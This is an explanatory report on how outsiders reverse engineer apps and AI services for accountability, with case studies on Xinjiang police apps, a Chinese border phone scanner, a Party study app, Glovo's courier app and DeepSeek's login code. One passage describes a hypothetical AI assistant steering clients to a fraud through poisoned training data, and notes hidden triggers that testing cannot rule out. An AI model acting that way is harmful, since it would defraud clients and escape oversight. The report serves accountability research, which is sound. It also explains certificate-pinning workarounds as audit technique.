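# Reverse engineering as a tool for external accountability of deployed AI systems

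## What an outsider can reach in a deployed AI system

Reverse engineering means working out how a finished product functions by examining it, without its design documents. Engineers have long done it to repair machines whose makers are gone and to study competitors' goods, and security researchers do it to find flaws in software. Journalists, human rights organisations and academics now use it for external accountability, which means making a developer or operator answer for a system on evidence that outsiders have gathered. Their targets include surveillance apps, search engines, welfare algorithms and AI models that run on a company's own computers. How much they can learn depends on which parts of the system they can access.

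### One request, followed through

Suppose a customer opens a lender's app on her phone and asks its AI assistant whether she could borrow 3,000 euros. The app adds any other data it is programmed to collect, such as the phone's language or an account number, then encrypts everything and sends it over the network. Software on the lender's servers looks up her account, puts a system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) before her question, and passes everything to the language model, which may run on another company's machines. The model computes a reply using its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The app displays the reply, but the lender may also store it or turn it into a score that a loan officer reads a week later.

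A deployed AI system is made up of the app, the network link, the server software, the model and the operator's use of the result. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) observes that modern AI systems rarely consist of a single model, and that a model's benchmark score therefore gives only a narrow view of the whole system.

The app is the only one of these five parts that an outsider can get a copy of. *Vetting the Security of Mobile Apps*, a 2019 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that apps from a store normally come without the source code that programmers wrote. A decompiler can turn an app's machine-readable code back into something close to that source code. According to the guide, this is relatively easy for byte code, the form in which Android apps mostly come, and difficult for machine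 code, which runs directly on the phone's processor.

An outsider can observe the network link. The phone's owner can often arrange to read its traffic unencrypted, and an observer elsewhere on the line, without the keys, can still record the time, size and direction of each packet of data. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) writes this record for n packets as F = {(t₁, s₁, d₁), …, (tₙ, sₙ, dₙ)}. In these attacks, the observer trains a program on labelled records of this kind, then uses it to infer from a new record which model is answering and what category of prompt the user sent.

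An outsider can mostly only make inferences about the server software and the model. If the assistant refuses to discuss a loan, the refusal may come from the model's training, from the system prompt, or from a filter that discards the model's reply. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a person who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot study such a filter separately from the rest of the system. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download a Llama 4, Qwen or DeepSeek model and examine its internals, but the downloaded copy is not the service a customer uses. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models, therefore records the provider separately from the model, along with the provider's price, context length (how much text the model can take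 in at once) and response times.

How the operator uses the system's results is the least technical part, and outsiders learn about it mostly from documents, staff and the people affected. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit*, a 2025 guide for campaigners and reporters, describes an investigation of Sweden's Social Insurance Agency in which investigators worked without the algorithm's inputs and instead tested data on its decisions for bias.

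### Static, dynamic and traffic analysis

Static analysis is reading a program's code and files without running it. The analyst tries to reason about everything the program could do on any input, which takes a lot of labour. In taint analysis, a common task, the analyst follows a piece of sensitive data from where the app reads it to any place where it could leave the phone. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis* (2026) uses a language model for this task. The tool JADX decompiles the app, Ghidra opens any parts in machine code, and the model explores the recovered code by querying both tools. Because the model can report a data flow that does not exist, the researchers analyse each app N times with the same prompt and accept a flow only if it appears in at least ⌊N/2⌋ + 1 runs, such as three out of five. This vote removes one-off errors but not mistakes the model makes every time.

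Dynamic analysis means running a program and recording what it does, either on a real phone or on an emulator, which is software that imitates a phone. An emulator gives the analyst more control, but a real phone gives a more accurate picture, and some malicious software changes its behaviour when it detects an emulator. The analyst sees only how the program responds to the inputs she tries, and NIST warns that such tests are unlikely to reach all of the code.

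Traffic analysis means recording and studying the data a device exchanges with servers. It often accompanies dynamic analysis, because the app has to be running to produce traffic. It doesn't show what happens inside the server.

### Levels of access

Researchers usually distinguish three levels of access to an AI model and its surroundings. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) defines them by what an investigator can obtain. Black-box access covers inputs, outputs and outward behaviour such as timing. Grey-box access adds logs, prompts, settings, the documents the system retrieves and records of the tools it used. White-box access covers the weights and the training data.

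Their paper describes an imaginary case in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that made the model has white-box access and can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has grey-box access and can show that a suspicious document in its retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, which supports a conclusion of medium confidence. A regulator with black-box access can demonstrate that the harmful pattern exists, but cannot tell whether it was caused by the model or by the material the firm gave it. The people harmed first tend to have the least access to the evidence that would best explain the harm.

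Authors define grey-box access differently, so two auditors who both report it may have seen quite different things. Casper and colleagues use the term for a partial view inside the model itself, such as its internal activations or the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. They class access to source code, documentation and training data separately, as "outside-the-box" access. From here on, this report uses "grey-box access" in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's sense.

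Vadlamani and colleagues assign white-box access to a company's internal teams, grey-box access to trusted third-party auditors, either of the two to regulators, and black-box access to outside researchers, civil society and ordinary users. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) links a similar set of levels to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and suggests that black-box access might be enough for a minor update or a model that poses low systemic risk. Both schemes describe what companies could or should grant. In practice, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties' access to the most advanced systems depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to black-box queries.

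One exception is Rotterdam, where Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the source code, trained model file and raw data of the city government's welfare algorithm. Amnesty International describes this degree of access as very rare. When a private company does not cooperate, an outsider studying its model has only the access to it that any customer has.

The person examining the lender's product may still have a very good view of the app. She has the app's code, can watch the traffic from her own phone, and has black-box access to everything beyond it. Using a single label for the whole investigation hides these differences in access.

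### Six questions

Reports about apps and AI services tend to run together six questions that need different evidence:

1. Is a function present in the code?
2. Does it run?
3. What data leaves the device?
4. What does the server do with the data?
5. How does the model tend to behave?
6. Can a hidden behaviour be ruled out?

In the lender example, a hypothetical analyst suspects that the company judges applicants by the people in their phone's contact list. She decompiles the app and finds a function that reads the contacts. This shows that the code is present, but it may never run, because programmers leave dead code behind and bundle in other firms' software whole. She installs the app on a test phone, applies for a loan, and confirms that the function runs. It could still just count the contacts and keep the total on the phone, but the recorded traffic shows the app sending 140 names and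 phone numbers to the lender's server.

The analyst cannot directly see what the lender does with the contact list after that. The lender might delete it after a fraud check, keep it for marketing, or insert it in the prompt. Even if a former employee produces documents proving that the list goes into the prompt, the model's replies may not depend on it. To test this, the analyst submits 200 pairs of applications that are alike except for the contact list, and finds no consistent difference in the replies. This is evidence about how the service treats ordinary applications, but it does not rule out a trigger, an input that switches on behaviour otherwise absent, such as one particular name among the contacts.

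If an app has no code for collecting certain data, an outsider also cannot reliably conclude that the system does not use such data. Even if the app had contained no function for reading contacts, the lender could still have bought similar data from a broker and joined it to the loan application on the server.

In February 2025, *Researchers link DeepSeek's chatbot to Chinese Mobile* (Tau, 2025), an Associated Press report, described heavily disguised code on the web login page of the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot. The code had links to computer systems of China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company barred from operating in the United States. Feroot Security, a Canadian firm, had found the code, and the Associated Press took the finding to two academics, Joel Reardon in Calgary and Serge Egelman in Berkeley, who confirmed the links. Tests of logins in North America showed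 no data going to China Mobile, but they could not rule out transfers for other users. Reardon thought it likely that the connection was active for some users or some ways of logging in. That is a reasonable guess from the code, but the evidence showed only that the code was present, not that it ran or sent data. The tests covered only the website, not the phone app.

### Where the practice came from

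In *Rage against the algorithms* (2013), Nicholas Diakopoulos, then a fellow at Columbia University's journalism school, named the method "algorithmic accountability reporting". He described it as essentially reverse engineering, in which a reporter varies a system's inputs, observes the outputs, and infers how the system turns one into the other. He had done this himself by entering hundreds of queries about sex and violence into search engines to see which ones produced no suggested completions.

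The full-length report that followed, Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014), examines five newsroom cases and draws lessons from reporters' mistakes as well as their successes. Michael Keller of the Daily Beast wanted to know which misspelled words the iPhone did not correct. He first queried the phone's API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another, but then noticed that typing some of the uncorrected words by hand did trigger a correction. He had to start again with simulated phones and scripted typing. ProPublica collected thousands of emails from Barack Obama's 2012 campaign and inferred in one instance that the campaign was targeting people by age. After the election, its reporters learned that the campaign had used donation history, which was correlated with age. Diakopoulos concluded that reporters still needed interviews and documents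 to establish why a system does what it does. His later article in the journal *Digital Journalism* (2015) put the case to academics.

Social scientists approached the subject through audit studies, which the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Researchers later sent employers matched job applications that differed only in the race a name suggested. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed auditing internet platforms in the same way and set out five designs. In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm. In a noninvasive user audit, they collect information about people's normal use of the platform, and in a scraping audit, they send it repeated automated queries. A sock puppet audit uses programs that pose as users, and a crowdsourced audit recruits real people as testers.

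Sandvig and colleagues had little faith in the code audit, partly because companies keep their code secret. Published code can also be hard to interpret. Reddit had released part of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what it did. An algorithm's behavior also depends on its data, so reading the code may not reveal discrimination that running it would. Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourcing was the most promising of the five methods. Most of their scheme has lasted. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, offered regulators a list of six methods that differs mainly in adding audits through an API.

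Non-profits, university researchers, human rights organisations and security firms do this work today, often together, as in the DeepSeek case. AI Forensics, a European non-profit founded in 2021, grew partly out of an Italian hacktivist project called Tracking Exposed and uses sock puppets, scraping and data that users donate. Northeastern University's Algorithm Auditing Research Group publishes its data and code. Amnesty International's Algorithmic Accountability Lab investigates governments' use of automated systems. Security firms provide much of the decompiling expertise, and human rights organisations hire them for it, as Human Rights Watch did to reverse engineer an app that police used in Xinjiang.

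## Reading the code of surveillance apps

In 2018 and 2019, investigators reverse engineered three apps that Chinese authorities used or promoted: one for police and officials in Xinjiang, one that border police loaded onto travellers' phones, and one for studying Communist Party doctrine. The Berlin security company Cure53 worked on all three and graded its findings on the same scale, so the cases are easy to compare. An investigator would examine an AI chatbot's app in the same way.

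### From an app file to readable screens

An Android app comes as a single compressed file called an APK, and the investigator first needs a copy of the right one. Human Rights Watch got the police app in early 2018, when it was publicly available. The border app came from the phone of a traveller who found it there. Anyone could download the Party app. Nothing inside an APK proves that anybody uses it, so the investigator must be able to show where the copy came from.

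The unpacked file contains the program's byte code, its images and menu text, and a manifest. The manifest lists the app's screens and the permissions the developer has declared it may request, such as permission to read text messages. These permissions show what data the app could take from a phone, but the investigator has to read the code to find out whether the app is written to take it.

Decompiled code lacks the programmers' comments, and many variables have stand-in names such as "localObject1", but the names of larger units often survive. The police app had units called "OverduePersonAddFeedActivity" and "MissPhoneTrailFeedbackActivity", so the analysts could guess their purpose before reading the logic.

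Much of the early work is plain text search, and the results make up a good part of Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “IJOP”* (2018). The analysts found a command that creates a database table with columns for a person's height, blood type, political status and "religious atmosphere". They also found a list of chat apps and VPNs (virtual private networks, which hide a user's traffic from the local network), and the address of a chat server through which the app probably exchanges messages with headquarters. After each find, the analyst searches for any other code that refers to it, since a table or list that nothing else refers to may be a leftover.

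The last step is to rebuild the screens. Android normally lets other programs open only screens that the developer has marked as open to them. Cure53 altered the police app so that a typed command could open any screen, repackaged it in Chinese and English, and gave it to Human Rights Watch with instructions. A researcher who knew Xinjiang but did not read Java could then look through the app herself.

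The forms for entering data mostly appeared as an officer would see them. Several screens that list records came up blank or crashed the app because nobody had logged in. For those, the analysts extracted from the code the names of the fields that the app sends to the server. This revealed data that no screen displays. For example, when an officer files a report on someone who has stayed abroad, the app adds the officer's identity and location. The assessment took ten days, and people did all the reading, some of which language models can now do.

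Decompiling an app answers the first of the six questions, whether a function is present. Opening the app's screens partly answers the second, since it shows that a form can run, but not that an officer ever fills it in. For the third, the code shows what data the app is written to send, but only a recording of its traffic would show the app sending it. Decompiling cannot answer the other three questions, which concern the server and the model.

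### The IJOP police app

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a policing system that gathers data about people in Xinjiang and flags some of them for investigation. Some of those flagged ended up in "political education" camps. Human Rights Watch described the system in February 2018 using government procurement documents, which listed cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones among its data sources. The documents did not specify which behaviour led to a flag, but researchers could look for this information in the app that officials use to communicate with the platform.

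Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (May 2019) analyses version 2.1.2.7762 of that app, dated 20 November 2017. Human Rights Watch did the first round of disassembly itself and hired Cure53 in late 2018 with money from the Open Technology Fund, which is partly funded by the US government.

Officials use the app to record personal information, report things they find suspicious, and carry out investigations that the central system assigns. The first data form asks for details as specific as a person's height and blood type. Human Rights Watch could not get the form's second page to appear, so it read the page in the code. The page has a menu of 36 "person types" that officials should pay special attention to, including people who have stopped using smartphones, people who do not socialise with their neighbours, and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm".

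The app assigns officers investigations, called missions. If someone other than a car's registered owner buys petrol for it, an officer gets an alert and chooses an explanation from a menu. If a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, the officer sees the dates and the meter reading, and can record that the resident is a farmer, is renovating, has bought new appliances, or has no explanation. For people the system flags at checkpoints, the code lists three possible instructions: collect information, hold for interrogation, or arrest immediately.

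One form records which of 51 internet tools a person uses, including WhatsApp, Viber and Telegram. Human Rights Watch describes these as tools the authorities consider suspicious, although the list has the neutral name "network_tool" in the code. Stronger evidence that the authorities consider such tools suspicious comes from other forms, which offer "VPN" as a type of suspicious phone content, and from interviews. One woman said that police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone and that the authorities took him to a camp shortly afterwards.

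The programmers had also left two mock missions in the code. One is about "Zhang San", the Chinese equivalent of John Doe, who is strongly religious and has repeatedly appeared in "inappropriate locations". The other, dated 25 September 2017, instructs an officer to check whether a man with a Uyghur name still lives in Urumqi, the regional capital, and to look into his family. The missions show what kind of investigation the developers had in mind when they built the form, though neither records a real one.

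To check that the app was genuine, Human Rights Watch showed the screenshots to one person who knew it, and he recognised them. This helps confirm which app it was, but not that each function worked. Former residents' accounts provide further evidence. A student said that an official had asked her mother how long she had had her phone number, then accused her of lying. According to the student, her mother then bought a SIM card with her son's identity card, and the authorities detained them both. The app has alerts for people who use a phone registered to someone else. Human Rights Watch had recorded these interviews for an earlier report, before it published anything from the code, so the witnesses could not have been repeating its findings.

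Cure53 graded each of its 24 findings by certainty. "Proven" meant that the code and the screen clearly indicated a human rights violation, "evident" that the code strongly suggested one, "assumed" that there were signs of one but not enough context, and "unclear" that the suspicion had not held up. The introduction to its report mentions four proven findings, but only three are graded that way in the headings, along with one evident, fifteen assumed and five unclear. The scale also combines a technical judgement with a legal one. The existence of a form for recording blood type is a technical fact, but calling it a violation requires a legal argument, and Cure53 left the final legal judgement to others. The analysts remarked that police might justify the electricity form, also graded "proven", as a way to find cannabis growers or cryptocurrency miners.

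Human Rights Watch left some of these doubts out of its press release. Cure53 found "religious atmosphere" in the database table but no screen that used the term, and graded the finding "assumed". In the release, Human Rights Watch says without qualification that the authorities are collecting this information.

### What stayed on the server

Human Rights Watch had no username or password for the app and did not connect to the platform's servers. Cure53 also avoided anything that might alert the people running them. As a result, some pages never appeared, and the central system remained, in the words of Human Rights Watch, "largely a black box".

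Most of the logic visible from the app took the form "if a, then b". For instance, if a driver was not the registered owner, officers were to investigate the driver. Human Rights Watch concluded that the platform might be less sophisticated than the authorities had claimed, since the state-owned contractor behind it, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), had promised a big-data program that would predict terrorism. But Human Rights Watch could not tell how far the central system used more advanced analysis. The app's simplicity is weak evidence about that system, because an alert about petrol or electricity would look the same on an officer's phone whether a fixed rule or a trained model had produced it.

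Human Rights Watch argued that countering genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the system, partly because the app rarely mentions it. The word "terrorism" seemed to occur on a single page, although another form lists violent terrorist recordings among suspicious phone content. Most of the listed behaviour, such as using a back door or getting a new phone number, has no obvious connection with terrorism, which supports the argument. The rarity of the word is weaker evidence, because the centre decides whom to flag and may use criteria that it never sends to a phone.

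### The Face++ correction

The report, as first published on 2 May 2019, said that the app used facial recognition from Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii, to compare people with their identity photos and to compare pictures on different documents. Megvii had told Human Rights Watch the day before that it had no relationship with the platform. Human Rights Watch printed this statement but kept the claim.

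On 27 May, Megvii contacted Human Rights Watch again after checking its access logs and finding that the Face++ account in the app's code had never been in active use. Human Rights Watch then confirmed that the Face++ code did not work. The code was also part of the log-in function, not where the report had implied, and would have recognised the officer rather than the person under investigation. Human Rights Watch published a correction and removed Megvii's name from its recommendations. The corrected report still describes the app as able to match faces with identity photos, but no longer attributes that function to Face++.

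The code was in the app, and the mistake was to assume that the app used it. An analyst can catch many cases of unused code by looking for a path to it from a screen the user can reach. Even a complete path may not show that a function is in use if it depends on an outside service, because the service works only if the account is active, and the provider is the one who can see that.

Cure53 had avoided a similar mistake. Human Rights Watch had found code for looking up books by their ISBN, the number under a book's barcode, and suspected that officers were scanning books to check them against a list of banned titles. Cure53 searched the recovered code, found nothing that used this function, and graded the suspicion "unclear". The function's text includes the name of ZXing, a free barcode reader, so it probably came with a bundled scanning tool.

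Failing to find something in an app's code can also mislead investigators. Human Rights Watch knew that the authorities treated links to 26 "sensitive countries" as grounds for detaining Uyghurs, and expected to find a list of these countries in the app. Cure53 found none, but pointed out that the app might refer to the countries by internal codes.

Human Rights Watch asked governments to impose sanctions on Xinjiang's party secretary, Chen Quanguo, and export controls on CETC and other companies. Its case also drew on procurement documents, official statements and interviews with former residents, so a government that adopted these measures would not be relying on the app alone. The two companies behind the app, CETC and its then subsidiary Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering, had not answered Human Rights Watch's letter by the time of publication. The one clear effect of the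 study was that a company it named checked its server logs and reported what they contained, which decompiling the app could not have revealed.

### The phone scanner at the border

In the border case, it was clear that the authorities used the app. According to Firstpost (2019), a tourist whose phone Xinjiang border police had taken later noticed an unfamiliar app on it. He kept the app and contacted the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the technology site Motherboard. A reporter from the newspaper then travelled to Xinjiang and found the same app on their own phone. Motherboard put the APK online, where others could check it. Cure53, the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and researchers at Ruhr University Bochum examined the app, which is known as both BXAQ and Fengcai.

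Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “BXAQ”* (2019) describes another ten-day project, in which analysts read the code, ran the app and inspected the file it produced. The app gathers calendar entries, contacts, call records, text messages and details of every installed app, and puts them in a ZIP file without a password. It sends this file unencrypted to 192.168.43.1. Addresses that begin with 192.168 work only within a local network, so the receiving computer had to be close by.

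The app has a single screen with three functions: scan, upload and uninstall. Cure53 inferred a likely routine from this screen and the local address. An officer installs the app on the unlocked phone, connects the phone to a police Wi-Fi network, scans it, uploads the results and removes the app. A small encrypted file with the time of the last scan stays on the phone. Press reports later supported this reconstruction. The Hacker News (2019), a security news site, wrote that police removed the app in most cases before returning the phone, and that its design did not suggest continuous remote tracking. The Guardian's story by Osborne and Cutler (2019), *Chinese border guards put secret surveillance app on tourists' phones*, included the line that the software "could be used to track movements". This is true only in the sense that police could use a copy of someone's calls and messages to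 infer where that person had been. They could not use the app to track anyone after removing it.

The app also compares the files on the phone's memory card with a list of fingerprints. Each fingerprint is an MD5 hash, a 128-bit number that a standard formula computes from the contents of a file. If L is the list, the app reports a hit on a file f when

MD5(f) ∈ L.

Identical files always have the same hash, while changing a single letter almost certainly produces a different one. There is no practical way to reconstruct an unknown file from its hash, so someone who decompiles the app gets the complete list of hashes without learning which files they represent. Cure53 could not produce a single match, and graded the claim that the app looks for forbidden content as "assumed".

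*Operation Honey Bee*, an account by CASA, the security research centre of Ruhr University Bochum, reports that the list contained about 73,000 files. To identify an entry, a researcher has to obtain a copy of the file elsewhere and match its hash to the one on the list. The Hacker News described the list as files related to Islamic extremist groups, including recruitment leaflets and instructions for making bombs. Press reports quoted by the Central Tibetan Administration, the Tibetan government in exile, show that it also covered harmless religious material, academic books on Islam and music by a Japanese metal band. These identifications prove that the search went beyond extremism, but they do not show what share of the list was harmless, because researchers could identify only the files they were able to find.

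The border study has better evidence than the IJOP study on the first three questions. The code was present, it ran on real travellers' phones, and the analysts had the file that the app uploads. They did not know what the police did with the data afterwards. On 5 July 2019, three days after the newspapers published, the computer emergency team for the European Union's institutions circulated a memo, CERT-EU's *Chinese surveillance app* (2019). It cites the newspapers' investigation as the origin of the story, so the investigators can take credit for this official warning, but the warning is not evidence that the border police changed what they did.

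### "Study the Great Nation"

The Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department and the technology company Alibaba developed "Study the Great Nation", an app with news, quizzes, video calls and chat. By 2019 it had reportedly been downloaded more than 100 million times. The Open Technology Fund asked Cure53 to look for unadvertised functions in the app, and a team spent fifteen days on this in August 2019.

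*Analysis-Report "Study the Great Nation"* (Heiderich, 2019) describes code "resembling a backdoor" in the app. The code starts a program called "su", which gives superuser rights (control over the whole phone), and then passes on any command it receives as text. Phones do not normally come with "su", so someone first has to "root" the phone by removing the manufacturer's restrictions. The app never requested superuser rights while Heiderich's team was running it, and they found no evidence that the code was in use.

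In the IJOP study, finding no use of the book-lookup code was a good reason to drop the suspicion. Finding no call to the superuser code is a weaker reason, because the developers had scrambled this app with a packer, a tool that hinders decompiling, and most decompilers failed on many of its files. The call could be in one of those files. The developers had also disguised some of the text that an analyst would search for. They stored a list of 960 other apps, including games, maps and payment services, as a string of hexadecimal digits. Decoding it showed that the app checks which of them are running on the phone. Heiderich graded the scrambling "proven", the only finding in the report to receive that grade. Scrambled code is evidence that developers wanted to hide something, but it doesn't show what, and many commercial developers scramble code to deter copying.

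The team also found that parts of the app that handle face images and email used DES, an old encryption method with a 56-bit key. Purpose-built equipment can try all of the roughly 72 quadrillion possible keys in less than a week. Other parts of the app used stronger methods. The Open Technology Fund concluded that the makers had chosen weak encryption on purpose. Heiderich's team called this arguable, and acknowledged that they could not tell from the code whether Alibaba or someone else was responsible for the weakness. They also could not find out whether a second layer of encryption protected the data on its way to the server. The mixture of strong and weak methods could be deliberate, or it could result from assembling a large app from components of different ages.

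The news coverage dropped most of these reservations. The Next Web's *Chinese communist party’s app is reportedly spying on its 100M users* (2019) said Cure53 had suggested that the app "has 'superuser' access" to over 100 million devices. This presented code of unknown use as actual access, and included phones on which the code could not have worked. By contrast, the Open Technology Fund, in the statement quoted in Good Morning America's *China's popular education app is a 'surveillance device in your pocket'*, had limited the claim to rooted devices and said there was no evidence of whether or how anyone used the access.

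China's State Council Information Office told the Washington Post that, according to the people who run the app, "there is no such thing as you have mentioned". If this meant that the app contains no such code, it conflicts with the decompiled passages that Cure53 published, which anyone with the same version could check. The statement could be true if it meant that nobody had used the code. The study drew press attention and an official reply, but the reply did not include the kind of server records that Megvii had consulted, so it did not settle whether the superuser code had ever run.

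## Intercepting what apps send

Cure53's analysts found weak encryption in parts of "Study the Great Nation", but could not tell from the code whether a second layer protected the data on its way to the server. A recording of the app's traffic could have shown them. Traffic analysis shows what data leaves the device (the third of the six questions) and, for any function that sends something, whether it runs (the second).

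### How an investigator reads encrypted traffic

Most apps encrypt their traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind the "https" in web addresses. When an app connects to a server, the server presents a certificate, a file that ties a cryptographic key to the server's name and is signed by an organisation the phone trusts. The app checks the signature, then agrees with the server on keys that nobody between them on the network knows.

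An investigator who controls the phone can place a program called a proxy between the app and the server. The proxy presents its own certificate, which the app would normally reject. But the investigator has added her own signature to the ones the phone trusts, so the app accepts the proxy as the server. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the real server and passes data in both directions. The investigator can read the data at the proxy, between the two connections.

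Some developers prevent this with certificate pinning. They build the real server's certificate or key into the app, which then refuses any other, even one the phone trusts. Pinning protects users from eavesdroppers, but it also keeps out auditors. Help Net Security's *Mobile privacy audits are getting harder* describes two responses, altering the app or changing its behaviour while it runs, both of which can fail. The article is about mopri, a set of tools for privacy audits of Android apps. Its developers planned for such failures by supporting more than one method. Mopri can use a proxy, or it can record the raw packets on the phone and try to recover the encryption keys from the running app. In tests, the proxy sometimes worked where recovering the keys did not.

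If both fail, the investigator still has the metadata, which includes the address of every server the app contacted. An advertising company's address in the metadata proves that the app contacted that company, but the app could have sent the user's location or just requested a logo.

Readable traffic takes work to interpret, too. Mopri looks up who owns each address, compares it with lists of known trackers, and reverses common encodings of the data. It then searches for values the analyst already knows, such as the phone's advertising ID. Investigators can also plant a value to search for, such as an invented name that could not have come from anywhere else. The search misses data that an app scrambles in an unfamiliar way before sending, so finding no match is only weak evidence that the data stayed on the phone.

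Mopri relies on a person to operate the app, because automated testing can miss functions and some apps detect it. It also records the screen so that analysts can match each request to what the user was doing at the time.

Two posts about the official White House iPhone app show what recording an app's traffic adds to reading its code. On 27 March 2026, Atomic Computer reported that the app ran live JavaScript from a company of Russian origin and that its privacy manifest, the file in which developers declare what data an app collects, falsely listed none. Three days later, it published the traffic it had recorded in a single browsing session. The app contacted several domains of Elfsight, a supplier of website widgets, and loaded Google's DoubleClick ad tracking. It also sent the notification service OneSignal a device fingerprint, a set of details that can distinguish one phone from others.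 The fingerprint is direct evidence against the manifest's claim that the app collects no data. Neither post's summary reports any data going to Russia. A script loaded live could also behave differently in the next session.

### The Glovo couriers' app

Glovo is a Spanish delivery company that operates in Italy through a subsidiary, Foodinho. In 2019, some of its couriers in Turin lost access to their accounts after taking part in a protest. According to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Unlawful location monitoring of Glovo riders*, the hacktivist project Tracking Exposed suspected surveillance and retaliation and began to look for solid evidence. Its work on couriers later continued under another name, a change that Reversing.works' slides *Reverse engineering per le masse* date to 2023.

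The researchers posed as a courier, ran Glovo's app on a modified version of Android and analysed its network traffic, according to *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. ETUI, the research institute of the European trade unions, worked with the researchers and published their report in 2023.

The researchers, Claudio Agosti and Gaetano Priori, also gave their findings to AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit. Its *Food delivery service Glovo* describes two main findings. First, the app sent couriers' locations to other companies outside working hours. Two of the recipients were Braze, which sends messages on behalf of businesses, and mParticle, which combines data about users from different sources. Both received the test user's phone number, email address and location when the user was not working a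 shift, and Glovo's privacy policy mentioned neither company.

The second finding was a "hidden rating". Couriers can see an "excellence score" in the app, but the researchers found another value that appeared in neither the interface nor the documentation. AlgorithmWatch wrote that this second score was active and rated the courier's performance. Glovo declined to comment on the score when AlgorithmWatch asked.

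Tracking Exposed informally warned the Italian data protection authority in 2022, but the authority rejected the warning because the data was too old. In 2023, the researchers gathered new evidence and sent a technical report that the authority could quickly check. Developers update apps constantly, so a recording of an old version is weak evidence of what the current one sends. An outside group that wants a regulator to act may therefore have to repeat its tests shortly before it complains.

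### What the authority could see

Garante Privacy's decision, *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), shows that the authority had opened a case before the outside report reached it. On 1 October 2022, a courier named Sebastian Galassi had a fatal road accident in Florence while making a delivery for Foodinho. An employee deactivated his account, and the system automatically sent him a standard message saying so. After press reports about this, the authority had a specialised unit of Italy's finance police inspect the company in December 2022 and again in February and March 2023. It received the outside report on 7 July 2023, added it to the existing case, and sent inspectors back on 26 July.

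This time they examined the backend, the server software behind the couriers' app, to check what it shared with other companies. They confirmed that Braze, mParticle and Google's Firebase service all received courier IDs. Braze also received email addresses and phone numbers, and Firebase received details of the device. The company acknowledged that other data could also leave through software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code from other firms that developers build into their apps.

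Foodinho evidently did not know everything these SDKs did. Engineers preparing its written reply found that a setting that let Braze collect couriers' precise location had been permanently switched on. The company said it had corrected this on 22 August 2023. The engineers also found leftover code from Firebase Analytics, a Google product that Glovo no longer used. Unlike the unused Face++ code in the Xinjiang police app, which had done nothing, this code might still have been sending courier IDs and city codes to Google.

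The company first told the inspectors that it located couriers only during booked shifts or, in countries with a different business model, while they were online. It later acknowledged that the app's Google Maps component also collected locations outside shifts and that the company's own systems received them, but said it did not use them. Garante Privacy concluded that the app had systematically sent couriers' locations to Google Maps and Braze when they were not working, without their knowledge. Until 22 August 2023, this happened even when the app was not active. Not using the data was no defence, because the company could have used it at any time.

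This confirmed the researchers' main finding from the traffic. AlgorithmWatch had called the recipients "unauthorized parties", but the authority accepted Foodinho's reply that they were contractors processing data for the company. It still faulted Foodinho for sending them more data than necessary and for not properly informing the couriers. Investigators can identify the recipient of data from a traffic recording, but they need the contracts to know what the recipient is allowed to do with it.

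Inspectors looking into the hidden rating found a value called "rating" in the data passing between the app and the backend, as the researchers had reported. Company representatives first said they did not know what it meant, then that the excellence score used it, and finally that it was left over from an older version of the app. They said the backend had given every courier a rating of 4.5 since 2021. The inspectors queried the backend themselves and got 4.5.

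The rating field was real, but its value did not measure anyone's performance. Traffic from several couriers' accounts might have raised this suspicion, because all of them would have had the same rating. But it could not have revealed the database table that the inspectors found next, which held a different rating between 0 and 1 for each courier, calculated from customers' feedback. Foodinho said it used this number only in a business model that did not apply in Italy, although the system also generated it for Italian couriers. Garante Privacy held that storing pointless and inaccurate ratings was itself a breach of data protection law. Foodinho removed the fixed rating in January 2024.

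### Findings that needed the authority's powers

Couriers could see their excellence score, but they couldn't see exactly how the system calculated it. Under questioning, Foodinho disclosed that it used four measures, taken over a courier's last 28 days on the platform, each on a scale from 0 to 5. In Florence, their weights were 45% for orders delivered (c), 5% for turning up to booked shifts (n), 33% for customer feedback (r) and 17% for working at times of high demand (h):

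E = 0.45c + 0.05n + 0.33r + 0.17h.

Recent work counted for more than older work. The system also rescaled each measure, and the total, against all the other couriers in the city. If the lowest value in the city was 4 and the highest was 5, it stretched that range to run from 0 to 5:

x′ = 5(x − min) / (max − min).

After the rescaling, a courier with 4.2 would end up with 1. Researchers working with a group of couriers might have been able to estimate the weights by watching how the couriers' scores changed. The rescaling makes this much harder, because a courier's score can fall when other couriers in the city do better.

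Couriers with higher scores could book shifts earlier. Foodinho argued that all couriers were free to choose when to work, but Garante Privacy obtained the company's own booking tables, which showed fully booked shifts every day in Rome and Milan, so couriers who had to choose late could lose work. The authority concluded that the score was an automated decision with a significant effect on the courier. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, entitles people subject to such decisions to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the result.

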